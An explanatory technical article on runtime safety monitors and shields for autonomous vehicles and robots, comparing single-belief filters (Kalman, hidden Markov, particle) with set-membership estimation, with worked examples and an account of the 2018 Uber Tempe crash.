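# Runtime safety monitors under uncertainty: single-belief filters and worst-case state estimation

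## What a safety monitor must know and cannot see

A runtime safety monitor is a program that runs while an autonomous system (a self-driving car, a warehouse robot, an aircraft that taxis itself) operates, and judges how close the system is to violating a safety requirement. Engineers add monitors because checks before deployment leave gaps. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons: complete formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system never breaks its requirements, is often infeasible for complex systems, and simulation tests rely on simplified models. A system that passes both can still fail when its surroundings differ from what the designers assumed.

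Safety requirements concern the physical world, such as whether an aircraft stays on the taxiway or a car keeps its distance. A monitor cannot observe these facts directly. It receives sensor readings, often after a neural network has interpreted them with errors. To check a requirement, it therefore needs a model of how the system moves and a model of perception errors, which it uses to calculate how likely each possible situation is.

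### Alarms and shields

Some monitors only raise an alarm. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles moving nearby. The monitor estimates the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold; the plane may then abort the landing. Raising the threshold reduces needless alarms but lets more dangerous approaches go unnoticed. An alarm is useless once it is too late to respond safely, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers set a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor.

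A shield is a monitor that also acts, by admitting or blocking each action the controller proposes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on shields for learned controllers, suggests that their main advantage is that they need only the controller's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings, so fairly simple checks can constrain a very complicated learner. However, somebody must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. *Follow the STARs* (2025) also requires minimal interference, meaning that a shield steps in only if the system would otherwise violate its specification. A shield with imperfect perception cannot meet this requirement exactly, because it cannot be certain whether a violation is coming.

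Sarwar and colleagues describe a cruise-control example in which the shield, which they call an enforcer, can also delay commands and insert its own. A car starts 95 metres behind another that drives at a constant 50 km/h, and a faulty controller issues commands that would eventually bring the gap below the required 10 metres. The enforcer delays an early command to accelerate until 1.29 seconds, when the gap has grown large enough, and inserts a command to cruise at 5.22 seconds. It suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds and inserts a command to slow down at about 10.67 seconds. The gap stays above 10 metres throughout. But the enforcer reads the gap, speed and acceleration directly. If it had to infer the gap from camera images, it could mistime every one of these actions.

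A shield that can only admit or block actions may also block every available one, and then something outside the shield has to take over. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) suggest ending autonomous operation or reverting to manual control. How well this works depends on whether the machine can stop and wait for a pilot, as a taxiing aircraft can but an aircraft on final approach cannot.

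### One turn of the loop

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways, and researchers on shielding have used it repeatedly as a test case. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, break the system into its parts. With a shield added, one turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The aircraft has a true state, which consists of its distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. Safety requires that the distance stay within 8 metres and the angle within 35 degrees.
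2. A camera takes a picture of the taxiway. The same position can produce many different pictures, since light and weather vary.
3. The network turns the picture into an estimate of the distance and the angle.
4. The controller reads the estimate and proposes an action: go left, go right or go straight.
5. The shield checks the proposal against what the network has output and what the aircraft has done so far, and admits or blocks it.
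6. The aircraft carries out an admitted action and moves into its next true state, and the camera takes another picture.

The controller and the shield both depend on the network's output, so a single misreading can cause both to fail. The controller proposes a wrong turn, and a naive shield allows it because it checks the turn against the same wrong position. Nothing crashes and no component signals an error. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review by Barak Or, chief executive of the firm STATE16, calls such an event a silent failure.

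As a partial remedy, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard between the third and fourth steps. It tests whether the network is likely to be accurate on the current image. Of 11,108 test images, 82.1 per cent passed. When an image fails, the system takes another reading, and after a set number of consecutive failures it aborts. The guard can keep bad images from reaching the controller, but it checks only the image. Determining whether a left turn is safe from the aircraft's present position requires a model of the whole loop.

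### States, actions and a model of perception

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the system ends up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Planners also attach a reward to each action, which the safety check does not need. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The outcome of an action can be random, but the model assumes that the controller always observes the current state exactly.

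In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the controller cannot see the state directly. The state still evolves according to T, but the controller receives only an observation whose probability depends on the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Many engineering systems express uncertainty as a bell curve around a single best position, which cannot represent two separate likely positions.

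For shielding, Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, write the observation part of the model as Z(o|s), the probability that perception outputs o when the true state is s. This is the perception model, and each entry in it is an emission probability. It covers the camera and the network together. Nobody has to describe how light falls on the taxiway or what happens in the network's 24 layers; it is enough to count how often each output occurs in each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet with the 11,108 images, whose true states they knew. For the aircraft's heading, sorted into three classes, the counts gave these emission probabilities:

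| True heading class | Network outputs 0 | Network outputs 1 | Network outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network almost always recognises class 1, but it mistakes class 2 for class 0 in more than a third of cases (744 of 1,972 images). A single accuracy figure for the whole network would not show this difference.

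Each row gives the likely outputs for a known state, but a monitor has to infer the state from an output. Suppose the network outputs 0. If the three true classes were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the heading is in class 0 is 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.043 + 0.377), or about 0.62. If the classes were instead distributed as in the test images, 63 per cent of which belonged to class 0, the probability is about 0.85. Both calculations use the same emission probabilities and differ only in the starting assumption, which in a moving system should come from the earlier readings and actions.

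These monitors work only if someone can list a manageable set of states and mark the unsafe ones. Scarbro and Mangal's version of TaxiNet has 16 states, one for failure and 15 that combine five bands of distance from the centre line with three bands of heading. However, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that systems built on learned representations often have no explicit low-dimensional state, or obtain one only through specially built perception modules.

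### Updating a belief

A belief b is a probability distribution over the possible true states, given what the system has observed and done so far. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a monitor using only the latest output would treat all places that look alike as one place. A correctly computed belief contains everything that past readings and actions reveal about the present state, so the monitor can keep the belief and discard the history.

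After each action a and output o, the monitor computes a new belief b′ in three operations. It predicts, using the dynamics to work out where the action may have taken the system. It then weights each state by the emission probability of the output that arrived. Finally it normalises, dividing by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one. In symbols:

b′(s′) = Z(o|s′) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / N

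Here N is the sum of the numerators over all states s′. The rule is Bayes' theorem applied once per step.

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates prediction. A robot stands in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, which the robot always recognises, and the other three look the same. At the start the robot is equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise it moves west. A move into the wall at either end of the row leaves it in place. Prediction gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot then does not see the goal, so the probability of the third square drops to zero. Dividing the rest by their sum, 0.667, yields 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second attempt to move east, again with no sight of the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so nearly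 three quarters of the belief lies on the last square even though the robot received the same uninformative reading both times.

A single-belief filter is a program that performs this update with one fixed T and one fixed Z, so it always holds exactly one belief. The update needs little computation, and it is exact if both models are right, but wrong entries in either model produce a wrong belief.

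### From belief to verdict

A belief describes which states the system may be in. Designers can separately determine, before deployment, which actions are safe in each state, assuming perfect perception. The result is a state-based shield, a table Ω that gives the set Ω(s) of safe actions for each true state s.

There are several ways to fill in the table. Scarbro and Mangal start from a set of states in which the system can keep itself safe, and put an action into Ω(s) if it leads from s to another state in that set with at least a required probability. For each action, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps, assuming the controller acts as safely as it can afterwards. They exclude the action if that probability exceeds a fixed limit. They note that earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available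 in the same state. That method always permits at least one action, but even the safest one may be very unsafe. A fixed limit excludes such actions, but sometimes leaves the system with no permitted action.

At runtime the shield has to apply the table without knowing which row applies. Scarbro and Mangal do it with a score for each action:

φ_a(b) = Σ_s b(s) · χ(s, a)

The factor χ(s, a) is 1 if Ω(s) contains a, and 0 otherwise. So φ_a(b) is the total belief in the states where Ω allows a, which is the probability that the action is safe according to the table. The shield admits a if φ_a(b) reaches a threshold β.

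Two states are enough to follow one complete verdict. Let the system be in state 1 or state 2 and stay there whatever it does, so that the prediction leaves the belief unchanged. The belief in state 1 is 0.5. An output o arrives whose emission probability is 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. Weighting gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for state 1 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for state 2, which add up to 0.55. Normalising gives state 1 a belief of 0.40 / 0.55 = 8/11, about 0.73. If action a is safe only in state 1, its score is also 8/11, and a shield with a threshold of 0.6 admits it. Had the other possible output arrived, with emission probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, the score would have been 2/9, about 0.22, and the same shield would have blocked a. (The inputs are the midpoints of ranges in an example by Scarbro and Mangal; under the least favourable values in those ranges, the first output no longer gets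 a past the 0.6 threshold.)

If the monitor admits action a at a score of 8/11, there is a 3/11 probability, about 27 per cent, that the system is in state 2 and the action is unsafe. This risk remains even though the probabilities are correct, because the evidence is ambiguous. Skurka and colleagues note that even what they call the ideal monitor, the one with the smallest average squared error in its risk estimates, can misjudge the risk because the readings do not determine the state. By choosing β, the designers set how much of this remaining risk they will accept for a single action.

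Monitors that only raise alarms use nearly the same calculation. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) assigns each state a risk r(s), such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps. When the system's behaviour is purely probabilistic, the monitor estimates the risk as Σ_s b(s) r(s) and compares it with a threshold. If r(s) is 1 in the states where Ω forbids a and 0 elsewhere, the estimate equals 1 − φ_a(b). Raising an alarm at risks above 0.4 is then equivalent to blocking a at scores below 0.6.

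### Two meanings of "point estimate", three of "worst case"

Both terms are common in work on monitors, but neither has a single meaning. Within one paper, Scarbro and Mangal use "point estimate" for a single guessed state, such as the position that a perception network outputs, and also for a single guessed value for each probability in the model, such as the 0.8 and 0.3 above.

A shield that relies on a single guessed state ignores how uncertain that guess is. In the two-state example, it picks state 1, the more likely state, and allows action a. It would do the same if the belief were 0.51 against 0.49. Kaelbling and colleagues consider it plausible to act on the most probable state in some cases but not in general, since a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

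A single-belief filter avoids this fault because it keeps both probabilities, 8/11 and 3/11. However, it still depends on a single guessed value for each emission probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that values computed from test counts have no statistical guarantee and may be arbitrarily far from the truth. Even a modest error can change a verdict. If the true emission probabilities in the example are 0.7 and 0.4, the correct score is 7/11, about 0.64, but the filter still computes 8/11, about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.7, the shield then admits an action that it should have blocked.

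A shield can take the worst case over the possible states, allowing an action only if it is safe in every state that remains possible, however improbable. In an example from Or's review, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, allowing for its reaction time and a safety margin. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres of clearance that the robot can rely on, the shield has to stop the robot or change its movement, even though the aisle is probably clear. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues apply the rule to a set of candidate states, which the perception component outputs instead of a single state. In the two-state example, the rule blocks action a whenever state 2 is possible, whether its probability is 3/11 or one in ten thousand.

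A monitor can also take the worst case over models, or over the beliefs that the models produce. It still uses probabilities but does not assume that they are known exactly. Scarbro and Mangal take the lowest score over every belief consistent with the observations. Skurka and colleagues take the highest risk over every model whose transition probabilities lie within learned bounds. Junges and colleagues consider unknown behaviour, such as the choices of a driver near the runway, where each way the driver might have behaved leads to its own belief. Under this rule, a state does not block an action if every candidate belief gives that state a very low probability.

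A third usage of "worst case" concerns the future. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds its shield from a game between the controller and the environment, and counts a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids violations whatever the environment does next. This reasoning is used to construct Ω, and it can take the present state as known. A shield may therefore guard against every possible future gust of wind and still rely on one guess about where the aircraft is now. Scarbro and Mangal's shield instead takes the worst case over beliefs about the present and treats the probabilities in T as exactly right.

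## How a single-belief monitor decides, and how unsafe actions get through

Single-belief monitors differ in how much of the belief they store and how much of that they use to judge an action. The simplest store a single state. A Kalman filter stores a mean and a spread, while hidden Markov filters and particle filters store a distribution over all the states. Each of these designs can let an unsafe action through even when the software runs as intended.

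### A single state

A monitor can reduce a belief to one state in two ways. It can take the most likely state, or it can take the mean, which is the average of all the states weighted by their probabilities. The mean exists only for quantities such as a distance or a water level, since "pedestrian" and "bicycle" have no average. In both cases the monitor then looks up one row of the state-based shield and admits the actions that row allows.

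This design takes almost no extra work to implement, because a table made for perfect perception works unchanged and a network that outputs one label or one position already supplies the input the table needs. However, the decision cannot use the threshold β, because a single state comes without a probability.

### A mean and a spread

A Kalman filter represents the belief as a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and stores only its mean m and its variance P. (With several quantities to track, it stores a list of means and a matrix of variances and covariances.) Prediction shifts the mean and usually widens the curve. A reading z whose error has variance R then pulls the mean towards it and narrows the curve:

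K = P / (P + R), m′ = m + K(z − m), P′ = (1 − K)P

Suppose an aircraft's predicted position is 5 metres to the right of the centre line, with a variance of 4, and a sensor reading with an error variance of 1 gives 7 metres. The Kalman gain K is then 0.8, the new mean is 6.6 metres and the new variance is 0.8. The limit for TaxiNet, the taxiing system, is 8 metres, so a monitor that uses only the mean would classify the aircraft as within the limit. But under the Gaussian, there is about a 6 per cent probability that the aircraft is beyond 8 metres. An action that is safe only inside the limit therefore has a probability of about 0.94 of being safe, and a shield with a threshold of 0.95 blocks it.

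If the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian with known variances, the true belief is Gaussian, and its mean and variance describe it completely. Learned perception often breaks the noise condition. Scarbro and Mangal note that the errors of neural networks need not follow any such simple form. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, simulated a water tank whose sensor has Gaussian noise most of the time but occasionally outputs "empty" or "full" regardless of the level. If a Kalman filter had a mean of 50, a variance of 4 and an assumed error variance of 1, a single false reading of 100 would move its mean to 90. Its variance would still shrink to 0.8, because the formula for P′ does not use the value of the reading. The filter would be wrong by 40 units and report a standard deviation of less than one.

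### A full distribution

A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions, in which the state changes at random and the monitor receives only outputs. A hidden Markov filter performs the full belief update, with one probability for every state, and its perception model can include occasional false readings. The prediction step needs up to |S|² multiplications, where |S| is the number of states. The 16-state version of TaxiNet needs at most 256, but a drone described by six quantities with 100 values each has 10¹² states and could need up to 10²⁴.

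Researchers in software verification arrived at the same filter for a different reason. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) counts a 2011 paper by Stoller and colleagues among the earliest on monitors that observe only part of what happens. Their monitor sometimes switched off to reduce computation, which left gaps in its record of the program. They used a hidden Markov model of the program to assign probabilities to what could have happened in those gaps.

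Bartocci and Grosu (2013), who worked on that method, describe its drawbacks in *Monitoring with uncertainty*. The filter often added more than ten times the computation needed to monitor the events themselves, mainly because every gap required repeated matrix multiplications. They and their colleagues then computed the updates in advance and stored them in a table, treating results that differed by no more than a small ε as the same. This made the monitor fast at any accuracy, but the table grew as ε shrank, and the designers had to know beforehand how long the gaps might be.

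Their third version used a particle filter, which replaces the list of probabilities with N random samples, called particles. Each particle is one complete guess at the state. The filter repeats a cycle:

1. It moves each particle to a next state, drawn at random from the transition probabilities.
2. It gives each particle a weight equal to the emission probability of the output that arrived.
3. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that copies of those that fit the output replace those that do not.

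*MapReduce Particle Filtering with Exact Resampling and Deterministic Runtime* (2017) approximates the average of any function f over the belief as Σ w_i f(x_i), where x_i is a particle, w_i is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If f is 1 where an action is safe and 0 elsewhere, the sum is the score φ from the belief-based shield.

The amount of computation depends on the number of particles rather than the number of states, so designers can trade accuracy for speed. Sampling adds random error to the score. If the correct score is 0.94 and the threshold is 0.95, a shield that draws 500 independent particles from the belief admits the action about one time in five, although the exact calculation would always block it.

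### One safety table, two ways to read it

Cleaveland and colleagues directly tested how much a monitor loses by reducing its belief to one state. Before deployment, they divided the continuous range of states into equal boxes. For each box s and control command u, they used a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of a model's behaviours, to find the probability that the system avoids all unsafe states for the next T steps. Where the model allowed several behaviours, they took the lowest probability. The results form a table of probabilities, G(s, u), whereas a state-based shield stores only yes or no.

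At runtime, the first monitor looks up the mean x̄ and reports G(x̄, u). The second averages over the whole belief b and reports

Σ_s b(s) · G(s, u)

For example, a belief might assign 0.8 to a box with a safety probability of 0.99 and 0.2 to a neighbouring box with a safety probability of 0.30. If the mean falls in the first box, the first monitor reports 0.99 and the second reports 0.85.

The case study had two simulated tanks, each holding up to 100 units of water and losing 4.3 units per time step. A controller could add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. Each tank requested water when its estimated level fell below 10 and stopped requesting it at 90. A trial failed if either tank ran empty or overflowed. With 101 levels per tank and five controller settings, the table covered 51,005 starting situations. Computing the table took about 24 hours with 50 copies of the model checker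 running in parallel. Of 500 trials of 50 steps each, 74 failed. At every step, the monitors estimated the probability of staying safe for the next ten steps. A third monitor used the table's entry for the true state, which no real system could do.

| What the monitor used | Calibration error | Overconfidence only | Mean squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the belief | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
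| Whole belief | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the estimates into ten bins and compared the average estimate in each bin with how often the system stayed safe. The next column includes only the bins in which the monitor was too optimistic. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher safety estimate than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

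Using the whole belief reduced the overconfidence error by a factor of about nine and brought the AUC almost to the level of the monitor that was given the true state. Most of the remaining error in these trials therefore came from uncertainty about the next ten steps, and little came from uncertainty about the current water level.

Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that the whole-belief monitor is conservative, meaning that the system stays safe in at least a fraction p of the cases where the monitor outputs a safety probability of p. The proof rests on three assumptions. First, the model behind G must never overestimate safety. They could not prove this for the perception part, which they had estimated from simulated errors, but the true-state monitor's results support it. Second, the filter must be calibrated, so that a state given a probability of 0.2 is the true one 20 per cent of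 the time. The tank filter came close, with a calibration error of 0.0066. Third, once the true state is known, the monitor's estimate must add no information about future safety.

If the researchers' explanation for the high AUC is right, that last assumption holds only approximately. They suspect that the belief contains information about how well the filter will perform over the next few steps. This is plausible, since the controller acts on the filter's estimate and a bad estimate leads to bad commands.

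The tanks were also an easy test, because the researchers had designed the sensor noise and knew its variance. Calibration error is averaged over all occasions, so a filter can have a very small error overall and still be wrong nearly every time in one rare situation, such as a person crossing a dark road.

### Why keep only one belief?

If the model is right, no other estimate computed from the same readings has a smaller mean squared error than the expected risk, the average risk over the belief. Skurka and colleagues state this for hidden Markov models, and the proof is short. Let R be the true risk, which depends on the hidden state, let τ be the readings so far, and let m be the number the monitor reports. Then

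E[(R − m)² | τ] = Var(R | τ) + (E[R | τ] − m)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after the readings, and it does not depend on m. The second term is zero exactly when m equals the expected risk E[R | τ].

A designer also needs the expected risk to weigh admitting an unsafe action against blocking a safe one. Suppose the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second. Admitting an action then has the lower expected loss when the probability that it is safe is at least 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. A monitor with the correct belief can make this choice from the expected risk alone, which a small system can compute in a few hundred multiplications.

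However, a small mean squared error does not show that a monitor is safe. Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.9 to a clear road and 0.1 to a pedestrian on it, and the risk is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A monitor that reports the expected risk of 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.09, while one that reports zero risk has an error of 0.10. The second monitor never warns of the pedestrian, yet its error is only 0.01 higher. For the same reason, the small difference in mean squared error between the first two water-tank monitors is weak evidence of how they would compare in a rare emergency.

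The condition that the model is right is also hard to meet, and Skurka and colleagues describe getting a sufficiently accurate model as a key challenge for this kind of monitor. Some of the failures below occur even when the belief is correct, because the monitor discards part of it. Others result from a wrong model or an approximate filter.

### Discarding the rest of the belief

Suppose the belief is again 0.9 for "clear" and 0.1 for "pedestrian", and the proposed action is to continue driving, which is safe only if the road is clear. The most-likely-state rule assumes the road is clear and allows the action. A shield that uses the whole belief gives the action a score of 0.9 and blocks it if the threshold is 0.95. If the belief is correct and this situation arises 1,000 times, the most-likely-state rule lets the car continue towards a pedestrian about 100 times.

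With two states, the rule in effect applies a threshold of 0.5, whatever level of risk the designers intended. With more states, the rule can admit an action even when danger is more likely than not. Suppose the belief assigns a probability of 0.4 to "clear" and 0.2 to each of three positions in which a pedestrian might stand. "Clear" is the most likely single state, so the rule admits the action, although the probability of a pedestrian is 0.6. Dividing the road into finer positions would make this error more likely, because it spreads the probability of danger over more states.

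A monitor that uses the mean of the belief fails in a different way. Suppose a network confuses left and right, and the belief puts an aircraft 9 metres to the left or 9 metres to the right of the centre line with equal probability. Both positions are outside the 8-metre limit, but the monitor uses their mean, which is exactly on the centre line. The belief gives that position zero probability, and the table allows the most freedom there.

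Using the variance as well as the mean helps, but not always enough. Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.9 to the aircraft being on the centre line and 0.1 to it being 10 metres to the right. A Gaussian with the same mean (1 metre) and standard deviation (3 metres) puts only about 1.1 per cent of its probability outside the limit, compared with 10 per cent for the full belief. A shield that requires at least a 0.95 probability of safety would block the action if it used the full belief but allow it if it used the Gaussian.

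### A misreading that testing never produced

Suppose engineers test a perception network on 20 images of an obstacle, and it never outputs "clear". The simplest estimate of the misreading rate is then zero. If the network outputs "clear" once in operation, the belief update multiplies the probability of an obstacle by zero, and the filter assigns probability 1 to the road being clear.

Twenty images are too few to justify that certainty. If the network misread 5 per cent of obstacles, a test of 20 independent images would show no errors 36 per cent of the time. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for zero errors in 20 trials extends up to an error rate of 16.8 per cent. Scarbro and Mangal warn that estimates from finite data are most misleading for pairs of state and output that were rare in the tests, and a dangerous misreading by a good network is likely to be such a pair.

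Take 0.168 as the true rate, a prior probability of 0.3 for the obstacle, and a probability of 0.95 that the network outputs "clear" when the road is clear. After one "clear" reading, the correct probability of an obstacle is

(0.3 × 0.168) / (0.3 × 0.168 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

A shield with the correct model would score "continue" at 0.93 and block it at a threshold of 0.95. The filter with the zero scores it at 1, so its shield would allow the action at any threshold.

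Later evidence does not correct the mistake. Suppose the network outputs "obstacle" twice in a row, and its errors are independent. With the correct rates, the probability of an obstacle rises from 7 per cent to 56 per cent and then to 95 per cent. The filter's probability stays at zero, because zero times any emission probability is zero.

Once the filter gives an obstacle zero probability, only the transition model can raise it again. If the model allows a new obstacle to appear with a probability of 0.001 per step, the prediction step adds that much probability before each reading. The same filter then reaches about 2 per cent after the first "obstacle" reading, 30 per cent after the second and 89 per cent after the third. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with one reading every tenth of a second would cover about 6 metres in that time. If the model treats the obstacle as a fixed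 object that cannot appear, the probability stays at zero regardless of later readings.

A common fix is to add one imaginary observation of each output before computing the rates. With two possible outputs, the estimate becomes 1/22, or about 0.045, and one "clear" reading leaves a 2 per cent probability of an obstacle, so the filter can now recover. But the 0.045 comes from a convention rather than from evidence that the rate is that low. The score of 0.98 also still passes the 0.95 threshold, although the correct score may be 0.93.

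The TaxiNet table contains such a zero, for output 2 when the true heading is in class 1. A filter built from those rounded rates would exclude class 1 after a single output of 2. If an output has probability zero in every state that still has nonzero probability under the current belief, the normalising total N is also zero and the update is undefined. Designers have to decide in advance what the monitor does in that case, and blocking every action is a safer default than keeping the old belief.

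### Particles that miss a rare state

A particle filter can leave out a possible state even if every probability in its model is correct. Suppose the correct belief gives a dangerous state a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that none of 500 independently drawn particles lands in that state is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. The filter needs about 3,000 particles for a 95 per cent chance that at least one lands there, and about 3 million if the state's probability is one in a million.

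The loss hardly matters at first, because a probability of 0.001 does not change the verdict at a threshold of 0.95. It matters when a later reading points to the missing state. Suppose an output has an emission probability of 0.9 in the dangerous state and 0.001 in all the others. The correct probability of danger rises from 0.001 to 0.47, but a filter with no particle in that state still estimates zero. If the filter happened to have a single particle there, it would estimate 0.64, which is too high. So two monitors with the same model and readings can reach opposite verdicts by chance.

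Resampling makes such losses more common. If one of 500 equally weighted particles is in the dangerous state and the filter draws each new particle independently, there is a 37 per cent chance that no copy survives the next draw. Repeated resampling after uninformative readings can therefore remove a state that no evidence has contradicted. Designers often add small random changes to the particles, which Cleaveland and colleagues mention as a way to stop them all collapsing onto the same value. This may restore a position a few centimetres away, but it cannot easily restore the possibility that an object is a pedestrian once every particle represents it as a parked car.

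Bartocci and Grosu found that gaps in the record increase the number of particles needed, because the particles spread across more states while no readings arrive. In their setting, a low-overhead partial observation at the end of each gap helps concentrate the particles again. A robot might do the same with a simple distance sensor after its camera has been blinded, as long as the sensor does not fail for the same reason as the camera.

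### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published a second-by-second record of what the driving software had computed. The record shows what can happen when a system commits to one interpretation of an object and drops earlier evidence each time the interpretation changes.

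The software put every detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". To predict where the object would go, it combined a typical goal for the class, such as following the lane, with the object's earlier positions. But if the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and predicted a path as if the object were new. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. The record of the last seconds runs as follows:

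| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
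| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, tracked her until the end, and reported no sensor fault. But it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Her successive positions would have shown this movement whether the label was "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other".

Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the software had no built-in goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from observed speeds, but only for an object that it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. When the label lasted long enough for a history to build up, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane. In belief-filter terms, the dynamics model gave too little probability to her actual movement.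 A full distribution over the four classes would have kept more of the evidence, but with the same path model the software could still have predicted the wrong movement.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It recognised an emergency, but Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second in emergencies, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator received no alert during that second. By the end of it, braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared could not prevent a collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake that hard just to soften an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour).

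The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for removing the second operator from its cars, rarely checking its videos of operators, and having an inadequate safety culture. It added that drug use may have led the pedestrian to cross in front of the car.

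After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and added a goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version contained many other changes, so this test does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions. The correct classification at 4.5 seconds suggests that perception had also improved.

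## Tracking every state that is still possible

A single-belief filter can give a real danger too little probability, and its shield then allows an unsafe action. A monitor can avoid this error by tracking every state that the evidence has not ruled out, without assigning probabilities to them, and allowing only actions that are safe in all of those states. Such a monitor needs no emission probabilities, but its designers must know for certain which readings can occur in which states.

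### Predict, then intersect

Control engineers developed this method, known as set-membership or guaranteed state estimation, in the 1960s. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *Recursive state estimation for a set-membership description of uncertainty*, credit Witsenhausen with the idea. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, turned it into a step-by-step algorithm with evasive targets in mind. A pilot trying to escape does not turn at random, so any probabilities for his turns would be invented, but there is a limit to how sharply his aircraft can turn. Schweppe therefore assumed only limits on the target's motion and on the sensor's errors.

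Each update has two steps:

1. Predict: apply every motion that the model allows to every state in the set.
2. Intersect: keep only the predicted states that could have produced the new reading, given the largest possible sensor error.

Suppose a robot is between 10 and 12 metres along a corridor and moves forward by 1 to 2 metres. The monitor predicts that the robot is now in the interval [11, 14]. A sensor with an error of at most 1 metre then reads 13.5, so the robot must be in [12.5, 14.5]. Only positions in [12.5, 14] fit both the prediction and the reading. If the robot must stay below 14.5 metres, the monitor can confirm that it does without estimating where in the interval it is.

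With no readings, the interval would grow by a metre at every step. A reading cuts it to 2 metres or less, no matter how much time has passed since the previous one.

For several quantities and linear motion, the update is

S_k = (A S_{k−1} ⊕ W) ∩ {x : |Cx − y| ≤ σ}

S_{k−1} is the previous set, A describes the motion, and W contains all possible disturbances. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The last term contains the states that fit the reading y with an error of at most σ. This set is a strip because a sensor that measures only an aircraft's distance from the centre line does not restrict its angle.

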